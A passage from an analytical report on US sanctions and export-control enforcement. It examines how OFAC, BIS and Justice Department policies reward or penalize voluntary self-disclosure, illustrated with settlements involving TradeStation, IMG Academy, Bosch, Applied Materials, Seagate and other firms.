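OFAC then settled for $1,110,661, half the base penalty. It counted several facts against TradeStation, including the company's experience and its failure to test its controls. OFAC had sent the company a cautionary letter earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location-blocking software. OFAC counted in TradeStation's favor that it had fixed the problems quickly, cooperated, and earned less than $2,000 from the trades. OFAC also listed the disclosure as a mitigating factor, so it seems to have rewarded the disclosure twice.

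IMG Academy, a boarding school, committed 89 apparent violations by signing contracts with the two sanctioned parents and processing payments under them. It got no disclosure credit because OFAC was already investigating, although OFAC (2026) acknowledged that the school reported the violations as soon as it became aware of them. OFAC classed the case as non-egregious, and the schedule amounts totaled $1,720,000.

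The school's contracts also show how abruptly the schedule can rise. One parent agreed to pay as much as $98,867 for a school year, which the schedule counts as $100,000. The other's full-year contracts started at $100,549, which it counts as $200,000.

If IMG's report had arrived in time, the base penalty would have been no more than $860,000. Instead, the school paid the full $1,720,000, despite strong grounds for a reduction. It had no OFAC penalties in the previous five years, and OFAC recognized its substantial cooperation and new compliance program. Under the guidelines, cooperation alone would generally have taken between $430,000 and $688,000 off the amount it paid.

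The likely reason is that the aggravating factors canceled out the mitigating ones. OFAC found that the school showed reckless disregard for the rules by failing to check the parents' names, which matched entries on the sanctions list. The parents also had ties to a Mexican drug cartel, and the dealings continued for years.

Those differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap between the two outcomes came from disclosure. But OFAC set the base penalties differently because it already knew about one firm's violations but not the other's. Both firms reported after discovering their violations, so the difference in base penalties did not come from honesty or speed.

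The cases also show that OFAC has considerable discretion in deciding whether a case is egregious. It found that TradeStation had failed to take minimal care and that IMG had been reckless, yet it treated neither case as egregious.

### The objection that the discount is unpredictable

A firm deciding whether to disclose needs to know roughly what it will pay. The tables give it a starting point, but OFAC's later adjustments can vary widely. In recent cases, OFAC cut the base penalty by half for TradeStation and not at all for IMG.

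Undisclosed egregious cases vary just as much. In February 2026, OFAC settled with an unnamed American over 20 apparent violations of its Syria sanctions. The base penalty was $7,554,000, and OFAC halved it. In December 2025, it gave no reduction to Gracetown, a company whose dealings had benefited the sanctioned Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska. Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown Inc for Sanctions Violations* reports that the payments at issue totaled only $103,750, so the penalty was about 68 times as large. Gracetown had continued the dealings after receiving notice from OFAC, which helps explain the severity.

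Firms have few cases from which to learn how OFAC weighs such facts. Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counts 11 settlements and three penalty notices in 2025. One case, against the venture capital firm GVA Capital, accounted for about 81 percent of the total dollar amount.

BIS penalties are harder to predict because they have no fixed starting amounts or percentage reductions. Thompson Hine concluded that the 2024 changes gave the bureau greater discretion. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) advised that the decision to disclose still depends on the facts of each case, even though BIS wanted to encourage more disclosures. This uncertainty strengthens Troutman's concern that companies will fix problems privately.

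BIS defends its discretion by arguing that no list of percentages could cover every combination of facts. It also found that its old percentages misled firms, since a first-time violator might expect 25 percent off even if it had ignored warnings or done serious harm. When a commenter asked OFAC to set a range of reductions for firms that fix their problems, OFAC similarly replied that remedial measures vary too much, since one firm may retrain a single clerk while another rebuilds its whole compliance system.

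These are good reasons for flexibility about remediation, harm and past conduct, but weaker reasons for leaving the reward for disclosure uncertain. OFAC fixes that reward in the base penalty and still adjusts the final figure for other factors. BIS could do the same by removing "up to" from its table, though it could then no longer start lower when the full formula would be too harsh.

OFAC could make its decisions easier to predict, without giving up any discretion, by publishing how much weight it gave each factor. It already publishes the base penalty, the final penalty and the factors it considered, but the TradeStation and IMG releases do not give the weights. A company reading the IMG release cannot tell whether the school's cooperation earned a reduction that its recklessness canceled, or earned nothing.

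## What a firm risks by staying silent

A firm that fixes a violation without reporting it can lose more than the penalty reduction for disclosure if the government finds out. BIS can raise the fine because the firm decided not to report, and the Justice Department can prosecute if the violation was willful.

### When silence raises the fine

Before April 2023, a firm that found a violation and didn't disclose it lost the penalty reduction for disclosure, but its silence didn't increase the penalty. That month, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of export enforcement, issued a memo saying that BIS would treat a firm's choice not to disclose as an aggravating factor, a circumstance that raises the penalty. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Policy Memo to Incentivize More Disclosures of Export Violations* (2023) quotes his warning that firms choosing not to file "risk incurring concrete costs".

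Axelrod did not need a new regulation because, under BIS's guidelines, officials already had to consider how a firm had responded to a violation, including whether it had disclosed it. According to Mondaq's *Non-Disclosure of Export Controls Violation May Now Constitute an Aggravating Factor*, Axelrod announced that BIS would consistently use this factor against firms that did not report a significant violation their compliance programs had found. In September 2024, BIS made deliberate non-disclosure a separate aggravating factor. OFAC's guidelines have no matching factor, although they count active concealment against a firm.

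BIS's rule applies only to a deliberate decision about a significant violation, so a firm risks little under it if it never noticed an illegal sale or kept quiet about a harmless filing error. The rule is harder to apply when a firm suspects a serious violation but hasn't confirmed it. Suppose a compliance officer suspects that a reseller sent AI servers to China, a lawyer advises that the evidence is inconclusive, and the company closes the file. To use the rule, BIS would have to show that the company understood what it had found. The best evidence of that might be the lawyer's advice, which the company can usually keep confidential.

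Disclosure is still legally voluntary, since the export regulations impose no general duty on firms to report their own violations and BIS cannot fine a firm for silence alone. The rule also does not conflict with the right against self-incrimination, which American law gives to people but not to companies. But if a firm knows of a serious violation, staying silent now risks a higher penalty, while reporting it may bring a lower one.

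BIS strengthened the incentive to disclose by raising penalties for silence, which doesn't reduce penalties for firms that plan to break the rules and confess later. Bigger discounts for disclosure would have done so.

### Choosing not to look

The surcharge gives firms a reason to avoid learning about their own violations, a practice the agencies call "self-blinding". If a company investigates a suspicious sale and finds a violation, it must either report it or deliberately decide not to, which BIS penalizes. It can avoid that choice by not investigating.

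The Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments warned in their joint compliance note of July 2023 that a company cannot escape the disclosure decision by choosing not to investigate, because the penalty also depends on how well its compliance program finds and corrects mistakes.

Other parts of the export rules support this reply. Besides treating ignored warning signs as recklessness, they define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. A sales manager who receives three emails about a customer's ties to a Chinese military laboratory gains little protection by deleting them unread.

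The reply is weaker when the company had no warning to ignore. A company might audit its resellers every three years instead of every year, or review only one office's sales after finding a problem there. BIS would struggle to show that the company did this to avoid finding violations, since audits cost money and every company has to limit them. A company that investigates thoroughly and then stays silent leaves a record of its decision, but one that stops early may leave none. The rule is therefore easiest to enforce against firms with good compliance programs.

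### From the Division's own policy to a department-wide one

Prosecution is the greater threat, but only for willful violations. The Justice Department's National Security Division first issued guidance on self-disclosure in these cases in October 2016 and replaced it in December 2019, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Revises Guidance on Export Control and Sanctions Enforcement Policy*. The replacement applied only to the section of the Division that handles export-control and sanctions cases. The Justice Department (2019) modeled the new version's definitions on an existing policy for foreign bribery.

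By 2024, a company that disclosed, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement and no criminal fine, unless there were aggravating factors. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors promise not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions for a set period. Prosecutors could instead decline to prosecute without such an agreement (a declination), but companies had no reason to count on that.

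On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department replaced its various policies on corporate crime with a single Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy. It covers all corporate crime except antitrust, which keeps a separate leniency program (Justice Department, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*). The main change for export and sanctions cases was that a company that meets the conditions now normally receives a declination (Steptoe, *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*).

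The National Security Division confirmed on March 30 that the new policy had replaced its own. It also told companies to send disclosures of national security crimes directly to the Division. Companies had often gone to BIS or OFAC instead, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026).

### How a company earns a declination

To earn a declination, a company must disclose the misconduct voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix what went wrong in good time. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) sets out what makes the disclosure voluntary. The company must:

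- report in good faith to the appropriate part of the Justice Department;
- report before the department knows of the misconduct;
- have no existing obligation to report it to the department, for example under an earlier settlement;
- report before there is an imminent threat of exposure or a government investigation;
- report reasonably promptly after learning of the misconduct.

OFAC has no condition like the last one, but prosecutors can refuse credit to a company that waits too long. They can also refuse it when a company comes forward because it is about to be exposed, as they did with Extreme Networks.

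Full cooperation means handing over the relevant facts about everyone involved, preserving and producing documents wherever they are, and making employees available for interviews. The company also has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate any victims.

Aggravating circumstances can prevent a declination. Prosecutors consider how serious the offense was, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, and how much harm it did. They also consider whether the company has a criminal conviction or settlement from the last five years, or an older one for similar misconduct. None of these automatically rules out a declination, because prosecutors may weigh them against the company's disclosure, cooperation and corrective measures.

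Chip exporters face the most uncertainty about prosecution in the cases where disclosure would be most useful. A company that learns its advanced chips are in a Chinese weapons laboratory has information the government wants very much. But the same facts suggest a serious offense and severe harm, so the company cannot be sure that prosecutors will decline to charge it if it discloses them.

### What a late report earns

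A company that reports in good faith but fails the test for a voluntary disclosure can still benefit. Prosecutors call this a "near miss". One example is a company that reports misconduct without knowing that the department has already heard about it. The policy treats a company that disclosed in time but has serious aggravating circumstances in much the same way. The possible results, based on Debevoise's account and the Justice Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, are:

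| What the company did | Usual result | Criminal fine |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in time, with no aggravating circumstances | Declination | None, but the company gives up its profits |
| Near miss, or disclosed in time with serious aggravating circumstances | Non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with no outside monitor | 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the sentencing range |
| Did not report, but cooperated once caught | Prosecutors decide | Reduction of up to 50 percent |

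The first two rows assume that the company also cooperated and fixed the problem. The sentencing range comes from federal guidelines for calculating fines.

Suppose the fine range starts at $20 million. A company that discloses in time pays no fine, and a near-miss company pays between $5 million and $10 million. A company that stays silent until investigators arrive pays at least $10 million, which is also the most a near-miss company would pay. The fine alone may give a company that can no longer disclose in time little reason to come forward. The non-prosecution agreement is a stronger reason, since a silent company could end up with a conviction.

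The department modeled its current policy on the Criminal Division's May 2025 policy, which required prosecutors to recommend the full 75 percent reduction for near misses. Prosecutors can now recommend a smaller reduction, so a late report is less valuable and its value is harder to predict.

### Giving up the profits

A company that receives a declination must still give up what it earned from the crime. Lawyers call this disgorgement when the company surrenders its gains, and forfeiture when the government confiscates the proceeds. The amount can vary greatly depending on whether prosecutors count profit or total proceeds. For a company that sold $10 million of servers at a 15 percent margin, it would be $1.5 million if they count profit and $10 million if they count proceeds.

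Surrendering the profit removes the most obvious reward for breaking the law and confessing later, but the company may still benefit from having won a long-term customer or kept a factory busy during a slow year. BIS and OFAC can still impose civil penalties on a company that prosecutors decline to charge.

### Why a report to BIS or OFAC is not enough

Companies that report only to a regulator generally get no credit from prosecutors. The Division took this position in 2019 for conduct that might be willful, and the 2026 policy extends it to reports made to state and local agencies. Prosecutors can make an exception for a good-faith report to another agency, but a company cannot rely on that exception.

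The rule helps prosecutors because they need evidence early, while they can still search homes, seize shipments and question people who have not yet compared stories. If a company reports to BIS, investigates for 180 days and leaves it to BIS to refer the case to prosecutors, the suspects may have months to destroy evidence.

Companies may struggle to decide where to report, though, because a sale that at first looks careless may later look criminal. Suppose a server maker tells BIS that it failed to check a customer, and its lawyers later find messages showing that a manager knew the customer was a front. The company now needs to tell the Division promptly. If BIS has already referred the case to the Division, the company may be too late for a declination and have to argue that it reported to BIS in good faith. Reporting to both from the start would avoid that problem, but it would also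 suggest that the company suspected a crime.

### The first three declinations

Before the 2026 policy, the Division had announced three declinations for companies that disclosed export-control or sanctions crimes. (The first under the new policy went to the German company Bosch in June 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *DOJ’s Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works*.)

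MilliporeSigma, a biochemical company, received the first declination, a decision not to prosecute, in May 2024. One of its salespeople had helped a buyer, Pen Yu, pose as a member of a Florida university's research laboratory, which got Yu more than $4.9 million in discounts and other benefits. A university stockroom worker passed the chemicals to Yu, who repackaged them and shipped them to China with false export documents. The scheme ran from 2016 to 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Ringleader and Company Insider Plead Guilty to Defrauding Biochemical Company*.

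MilliporeSigma's compliance staff noticed suspicious orders, and the company hired outside lawyers, who told the Division a week later, before learning how far the scheme went. The company then gave investigators documents that helped them obtain search warrants. In its letter, the Justice Department (2024) also noted that the chemicals posed no significant threat in the amounts sold and that most of the exports had not needed a license. It required no payment because it regarded the company as a victim of the fraud and found that the company had made no unlawful gain.

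Universities Space Research Association (USRA), which licensed flight-control software for NASA, received the second in April 2025. Its employee Jonathan Soong had sold software to China's Beihang University, which is on the Entity List, and used an intermediary to hide the sales. He had also embezzled at least $161,000. USRA began to investigate after NASA asked about sales to Chinese buyers, and Soong at first fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyers.

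USRA disclosed the crime less than three months after hiring outside lawyers and within days of Soong confessing to them. The Justice Department (2025) gave weight to the small scale of the offense, which involved four exports of software in the least controlled category. USRA fired Soong, disciplined a supervisor, compensated the Treasury for the embezzled money and repaid NASA $94,000 of Soong's salary. It owed no further payment because it had not kept the proceeds of the sales.

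The USRA case shows that a company can sometimes earn credit for disclosing a crime even after an official inquiry. NASA's questions led USRA to discover the crime, but prosecutors still regarded the disclosure as timely and voluntary. The 2026 policy requires companies to report before an imminent threat of a government investigation, so a company in USRA's position today might have to argue that a customer's questions are not such a threat.

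The third declination, in June 2025, went to White Deer, a private equity firm that had bought Unicat, a Texas maker of industrial catalysts. Unicat had violated sanctions and export laws. White Deer reported the violations within weeks of discovering them, though about ten months after buying the company, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Declination For Sanctions Violations* (2025). The department's policy on mergers normally gives buyers about six months to report, but prosecutors accepted the later report.

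White Deer avoided charges even though Unicat's chief executive had taken part in the crimes, normally an aggravating factor. Unicat received a three-year non-prosecution agreement and forfeited $3.3 million. It must also report to the Justice Department each year on its compliance program, and when the agreement ends, its chief executive and trade compliance officer must certify that the program works (Radical Compliance's *Texas Firm Notches NPA on Sanctions Woes* (2025)). Unicat also had to settle with OFAC, BIS and the customs authorities, so a firm can still face substantial liability after a successful disclosure.

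These cases are weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a company that had profited from a crime its own managers planned. MilliporeSigma and USRA had each been deceived by a single employee and had gained nothing unlawful, and White Deer had inherited the violations by buying another company. All three also reported soon after discovering the violations, so the cases don't show how much delay prosecutors will accept.

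### The chance of being found out

A company that keeps a violation secret depends on everyone else who knows about it to stay silent, and BIS has given some of them a reason to report it. In the 2023 memo, Axelrod promised credit to anyone whose tip about someone else's significant violation leads to an enforcement action. According to Steptoe's *A Carrot and a Stick*, BIS will count the tip in the informant's favor in a future case, even one about unrelated conduct. A chip distributor could therefore report a competitor today and, several years later, claim a lower fine for its own mistakes.

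Employees can already earn rewards for reporting sanctions violations to the Treasury Department's financial-crimes bureau. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create a similar program at BIS for export-control violations. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill was pending in the House on June 11, according to Whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April.

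Under the House version of the bill, an informant whose original information led to a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Foreign citizens could qualify, and employees could sue an employer that retaliated against them (PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The reward on a $252 million fine, the amount Applied Materials agreed to pay, would be about $25 million to $76 million.

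IAPS's *Issue Brief* points out that a similar program at the Securities and Exchange Commission has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Rewards of this kind may be less suited to chip smuggling, because the government has to collect a fine before it can share it, and a front company in Southeast Asia may have no assets left by the time BIS finds it. Such a program would threaten established manufacturers and distributors more, since they can pay. They also have the most to gain from disclosing.

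Rewards would put those companies in a race with their own employees to report violations. An employee who suspects a violation could tell the compliance department or go straight to BIS for a possible reward. Once BIS opened an inquiry into the tip, the company would lose its disclosure credit under the prior-knowledge bar, no matter how quickly its lawyers were working. Prosecutors give companies up to 120 days to disclose in such cases, but BIS has no such grace period. If Congress passes the bill, BIS may need to add one so that companies have a reason to keep investigating complaints after an employee has gone to the government.

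A company that stays silent about a violation can be penalized until the time limit for bringing a case expires. For export-control violations, the government generally has five years, the standard federal period for civil penalties and most crimes. In April 2024, Congress extended the period for violations of the main sanctions laws from five years to ten. A company that hides a sale of servers to Iran must therefore avoid detection for twice as long as one that hides a sale to an Entity List company in China.

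The difference can also affect a company that does report. If the same customer was under sanctions too, the five-year review that BIS recommends could miss older sales that OFAC can still penalize.

### What disclosure does not protect

A company's disclosure does not protect the people who work there. The letters to MilliporeSigma and USRA both state that they do not protect any individual. The MilliporeSigma salesperson and Yu pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, Soong received a 20-month prison sentence, and Unicat's former chief executive also pleaded guilty. Their employers' evidence helped prosecutors build the cases.

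The department wants this result, and presents the policy as a way to reach guilty individuals quickly. But the policy creates a conflict of interest when the suspects help decide whether the company reports. A report that earns the company a declination could send the manager who approved an illegal sale to prison. If the board learns of the sale, it can reduce the conflict by giving the decision to directors who had no part in the sale.

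A company also gets no protection for conduct it leaves out of its disclosure. The MilliporeSigma and USRA letters allow prosecutors to reopen their investigations if they learn something that changes their assessment. A company that hides one diverted shipment could therefore lose the declination it earned by reporting the others, and BIS could count the decision to hide it as an aggravating factor.

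## Chip and chipmaking cases with and without disclosure

Chip-industry companies that reported their own violations to BIS have paid penalties of between 3 and 53 percent of the value of the goods. Applied Materials, which appears not to have reported, paid 200 percent. But Seagate, a hard-drive maker that also appears not to have reported, paid a smaller share than two of the companies that did.

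| Company and year | Conduct | Transaction value | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Sold hard drives to Huawei | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | Apparently not |
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | Shipped wafers to a company tied to SMIC | $17,101,679 | $500,000 | 3% | Yes |
| Exyte, 2026 | Caused transfers of factory instruments to SMIC | $2,850,030 | $1,500,000 | 53% | Yes |
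| Applied Materials, 2026 | Sent chipmaking machines to SMIC through South Korea | $126,250,150 | $252,500,300 | 200% | Apparently not |
| Teledyne FLIR, 2026 | Exported thermal cameras to China and Hong Kong | Not given in the order | $1,000,000 | Unknown | Yes, for at least 17 of 19 violations |
| Bosch, 2026 | Sold sensors and software to Huawei | $72,369,361 | $36,184,680 | 50% | Yes |

These figures come from BIS's orders, charging letters and releases, except for the value of Seagate's sales, which is from Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Seagate Fined $300 Million for Huawei Violations*.

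### GlobalFoundries, Exyte and Teledyne FLIR

GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, made 74 shipments to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company on the Entity List. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) traces them all to one data-entry error. A customer had asked GlobalFoundries to send its wafers to SJ for packaging, and someone entered the customer as the recipient instead of SJ. So the screening software never checked SJ against the Entity List, although SJ's name was in the address field for every shipment.

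GlobalFoundries knew about the restriction. It had entered SJ correctly for a second customer, so its software blocked that customer's shipments to SJ until BIS licensed them in 2021. For more than a year, the company made these licensed shipments while also shipping to SJ illegally for the first customer.

BIS (2024) credited GlobalFoundries' low penalty of $500,000 to the company's disclosure and cooperation. Disclosure alone cannot explain a penalty that low, because under BIS's current table it would have lowered the ceiling on the base penalty in a non-egregious case only from $17.1 million to about $8.6 million. The license probably helped, since BIS can reduce a fine for an export it would have approved, and it had already approved similar exports.

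Exyte's violations were smaller, yet it paid three times as much. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local distributors to supply SMIC's Beijing factory with 884 items, mostly flowmeters and pressure gauges. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the subsidiary knew who would receive the goods but did not realize that American rules could cover a sale between two companies in China.

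In a disclosed, non-egregious case, BIS's table caps the base penalty at half the value of the transfers, which for Exyte was $1,425,015. Exyte paid about $75,000 more, so BIS must have either raised the figure for other reasons or treated the case as egregious. The order does not show the calculation. The penalty was well below the statutory maximum, which Torres Trade Law puts at more than $5 million. Unlike GlobalFoundries, whose working procedure failed because of one incorrect entry, Exyte had no adequate procedure for such sales in its compliance program.

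Exyte's disclosure also earned it broader protection. BIS agreed not to bring further proceedings over the 13 transactions it charged or any transaction detailed in the disclosure. BIS's agreement with Bosch covers only the transactions in the charging letter.

Teledyne FLIR makes thermal cameras rather than chips, but its case shows how BIS treats a company that discloses more than once. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* describes two disclosures. The first followed a 2018 review that found the company had undervalued the American parts in cameras it built in Sweden. Foreign-made goods generally fall under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value, so the low valuations had made the cameras look exempt. The second followed in 2025, when an employee noticed one of eight exports to a Hong Kong address that BIS had added to the Entity List the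 previous June.

The order also includes a charge of evasion. In 2018 the company and a Chinese drone maker agreed on a "market collaboration fee", designed partly to raise the price of a camera and so push its American content below 25 percent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) reports that the company disclosed all 19 violations. The order mentions disclosure only for the valuation errors and the Hong Kong exports, which make up 17 of the violations, so it is unclear whether the company disclosed the evasion or BIS found it while examining the rest.

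FLIR had already paid $307,922 in 2021 over misrepresentations to BIS and other agencies. BIS (2021) called that violation egregious, although the company had disclosed it. The 2026 settlement came more than seven years after the review that prompted the first of its two disclosures, so a company that discloses may wait years to learn what it will pay.

### Bosch's missed warnings

Between September 2020 and September 2024, the German engineering company Bosch sold Huawei $72,369,361 of sensors and automotive software without a license. Although the products were made outside the United States and were in the least controlled category, they needed a license under the foreign direct product rule because Bosch or its suppliers had made or tested them with equipment derived from American technology.

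In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany confused this rule with the 25 percent test for American parts, and told Bosch's sensor subsidiary that its products were exempt. The subsidiary relied on that email for four years. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) lists the warnings it received in the meantime:

- In September 2020, a contractor that assembled and tested chips for the subsidiary warned it twice that US rules might bar sales to Huawei of anything the contractor had worked on.
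- That same month, Bosch's own compliance staff in the United States asked which equipment the subsidiary used. A senior manager replied that the products were unaffected and that a chip shortage left no time for the request. The compliance staff did not pursue it.
- In February 2021, an equipment supplier asked Bosch to certify that its machines would not make products for Huawei. Another compliance employee explained the restriction correctly, but the manager circulated the old email and factory staff signed.
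- In May 2023, an employee sent the subsidiary's leaders correct guidance that Bosch had given another unit. The managing director told the same senior manager to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you."
- In June 2023, a prospective supplier said its products could not go to Huawei without a license, and cited Seagate's $300 million penalty. The managing director concluded that the supplier was unsuitable.

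Bosch also had an automatic block on Huawei orders, which its compliance staff in Germany repeatedly lifted on the strength of the 2020 email.

When Bosch identified the violations, it stopped the sales, hired outside lawyers and reported to BIS and the Justice Department before finishing its investigation. Both agencies called the disclosure timely. They evidently judged timeliness from when Bosch recognized the violations, since its first warning had come four years earlier.

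That way of counting is fair to a company that honestly misunderstood the rules, but it also helps one whose managers avoided understanding them. Bosch maintains that its mistakes were not willful. The Department of Justice (2026) told the company in a letter that it had decided "not to investigate further", so Bosch's account was never fully tested.

The letter gives four reasons for declining to prosecute Bosch: its disclosure, its cooperation, its corrective measures and the adequacy of the BIS penalty. The corrective measures included adding 66 people to Bosch's compliance staff. The Department of Justice also said in *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* that there were no aggravating circumstances.

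### What Bosch actually paid

Bosch agreed to a civil penalty of $36,184,680 and to surrender $11,430,098 in pre-tax profits. It owed much less than the combined $47.6 million because each agency gave it credit for money it paid the other.

| | BIS penalty | Profits surrendered to the Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Full amount | $36,184,680 | $11,430,098 |
| Credit for payment to the other agency | $3,601,029 | $7,829,069 |
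| Cash due | $32,583,651 | $3,601,029 |

The cash payments total $36,184,680, the same as the BIS penalty, so surrendering the profits cost Bosch nothing extra. Holland & Knight (2026) mentions only the credit that BIS gave, which alone would imply a total of about $44 million.

Bosch's penalty was exactly half the value of the sales, which is the maximum base penalty in a disclosed, non-egregious case. Holland & Knight describes it as a 50 percent reduction for disclosure and cooperation. If BIS applied the maximum base penalty, disclosure saved Bosch up to $36 million, and the company's cooperation and new compliance staff did not lower the penalty further. Bosch could have faced a penalty of about $145 million if BIS had discovered the sales itself and judged the case egregious.

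After giving up its profits, Bosch was about $24.8 million worse off than if it had never made the sales, before counting legal and compliance costs. A company that deliberately made such sales and disclosed them later would have lost money on these terms. It could still have gained overall if the sales had brought benefits not included in the profit figure, such as a stronger hold on the customer.

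### Applied Materials

Applied Materials, like Bosch, blamed a misreading of the rules, but it paid four times as large a share of its transaction value. The company makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how the silicon conducts electricity. On September 25, 2020, BIS wrote to the company that it needed a license to send certain equipment, including ion implanters, to SMIC.

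The company had already been planning to finish some machines in South Korea in case BIS restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees that they needed to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean project. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company then partly built the machines in Massachusetts, shipped them to Korea with nearly all the remaining parts, completed and tested them there, and sent them to SMIC.

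Its trade staff reasoned that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. The staff put automatic blocks on shipments to SMIC, then overrode them whenever a machine passed their checklist. Meanwhile, the company was waiting for BIS to decide on its applications to ship ion implanters directly to SMIC. It feared that SMIC would turn to competitors before the licenses arrived, and expected that this would lose it $112 million to $150 million a year in ion-implanter sales.

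Applied Materials (2026) said it violated the regulations because it misunderstood them, and BIS accepted in its order that the company's staff had done so. But the company had received a letter naming the customer, and it designed a new production process around that customer. Bosch, by contrast, continued existing sales because of bad advice. Applied Materials' machines were also more sensitive than Bosch's consumer sensors, since SMIC needed the machines to expand its factories.

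The size of the penalty is the best evidence that Applied Materials earned no disclosure credit. BIS (2026) describes the $252 million penalty as the most the law allows. The base penalty in a disclosed case is normally no more than half the maximum, so BIS would have had to at least double it to reach $252 million. BIS also recorded Exyte's and Bosch's disclosures in their settlement agreements, but mentioned none in its announcement about Applied Materials.

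Disclosure probably accounts for only part of the difference between Applied Materials and Bosch. In BIS's table, the ceiling doubles when a company does not disclose and doubles again when the case is egregious. The two doublings produce the fourfold difference between the companies' shares. If Applied Materials had disclosed and BIS had still judged the case egregious, its base penalty could have been up to $126 million.

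Prosecutors' treatment of the two companies gives less support for disclosure. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations of Applied Materials without taking action. Bosch had to surrender its profits in return for its declination, though the credits covered the cost. Export crimes require willfulness, and both companies blamed their violations on misreading the rules, so prosecutors may not have had a strong criminal case against either. If so, the declination spared Bosch very little.

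Applied Materials must also complete two audits of its compliance program, and BIS may take away its export privileges for three years if the company fails to pay or to finish the audits. If the audits uncover possible violations, the company must promptly give BIS the relevant documents, but under the order it also "may voluntarily disclose" the violations. This seems to leave room for disclosure credit even though the company has to hand over the evidence.

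### Why Seagate paid a smaller share than Bosch

Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million hard drives on 429 occasions after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to such sales in August 2020. Its two competitors stopped supplying Huawei. Seagate may not have disclosed a violation, but it publicly announced that it would continue selling to Huawei. It became Huawei's only source of hard drives and signed a three-year cooperation agreement with the company.

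BIS (2023) called the resulting $300 million fine its largest standalone administrative penalty, but it was only about 27 percent of the value of the sales, compared with 50 percent for Bosch. The pattern is similar relative to profits. Seagate paid more than twice BIS's estimate of the company's net profits on the sales, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023), while Bosch paid about 3.2 times its pre-tax profits.

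This is largely because Seagate settled before BIS dropped its caps on base penalties in non-egregious cases, which were $250,000 for each undisclosed violation and $125,000 for each disclosed one. For Seagate's 429 violations, those caps came to about $107 million and $54 million. Seagate paid nearly three times the cap for undisclosed violations, which suggests that BIS considered its conduct egregious. Under the same rules, Bosch's base penalty for 109 disclosed violations could not have exceeded about $13.6 million if BIS had judged the case non-egregious.

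Seagate's penalty was severe by the standards of its time, but it was less than a seventh of the statutory maximum, which was about $2.2 billion for sales of that size. BIS demanded the full maximum from Applied Materials, so its discretion over undisclosed cases can affect the fine more than disclosure does.

### Smuggled AI chips and TSMC's notice

None of the six companies in the table was penalized over advanced AI chips. Cases of smuggling those chips often go to criminal court. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of networks that smuggled Nvidia's AI chips to China. Prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder and two others in March 2026.

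Voluntary disclosure matters less to chip smugglers than to the legitimate businesses that deal with them, such as a server maker that filled an order or a distributor that noticed its customer had no data center.

In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC notified the Commerce Department. The timing would not by itself rule out credit from BIS, because a private laboratory's discovery does not trigger the prior-knowledge bar. Under the Justice Department's stricter current test, prosecutors could refuse credit if TSMC reported because publication was imminent, as they did with Extreme Networks.

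Such a notice is also not necessarily a voluntary self-disclosure, because a manufacturer can tell the government that a customer seems to have deceived it, without admitting any violation of its own.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS had imposed no penalty that large by February 2026, when it ranked Applied Materials' $252 million penalty as its second-highest ever. The report may still have led other chipmakers to conclude, reasonably, that telling the government about a diversion would expose them to a record fine.

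### Cases missing from the record

Most companies that voluntarily disclose to BIS pay no fine and receive a no-action or warning letter, which the public seldom sees. According to Troutman, BIS officials describe fines after a voluntary disclosure as unusual. GlobalFoundries, Exyte and Bosch are among the exceptions, so the published settlements make disclosure look more expensive than it usually is.

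The settlements also overstate the average cost of not disclosing, because they exclude companies that hid a violation and were never caught. Nobody knows how many such companies there are. If most violations go undetected, the average cost could be far below what Seagate and Applied Materials paid.

BIS's published counts of disclosures and closed cases do not show what share of disclosures ends in a fine or what share of violations companies disclose.

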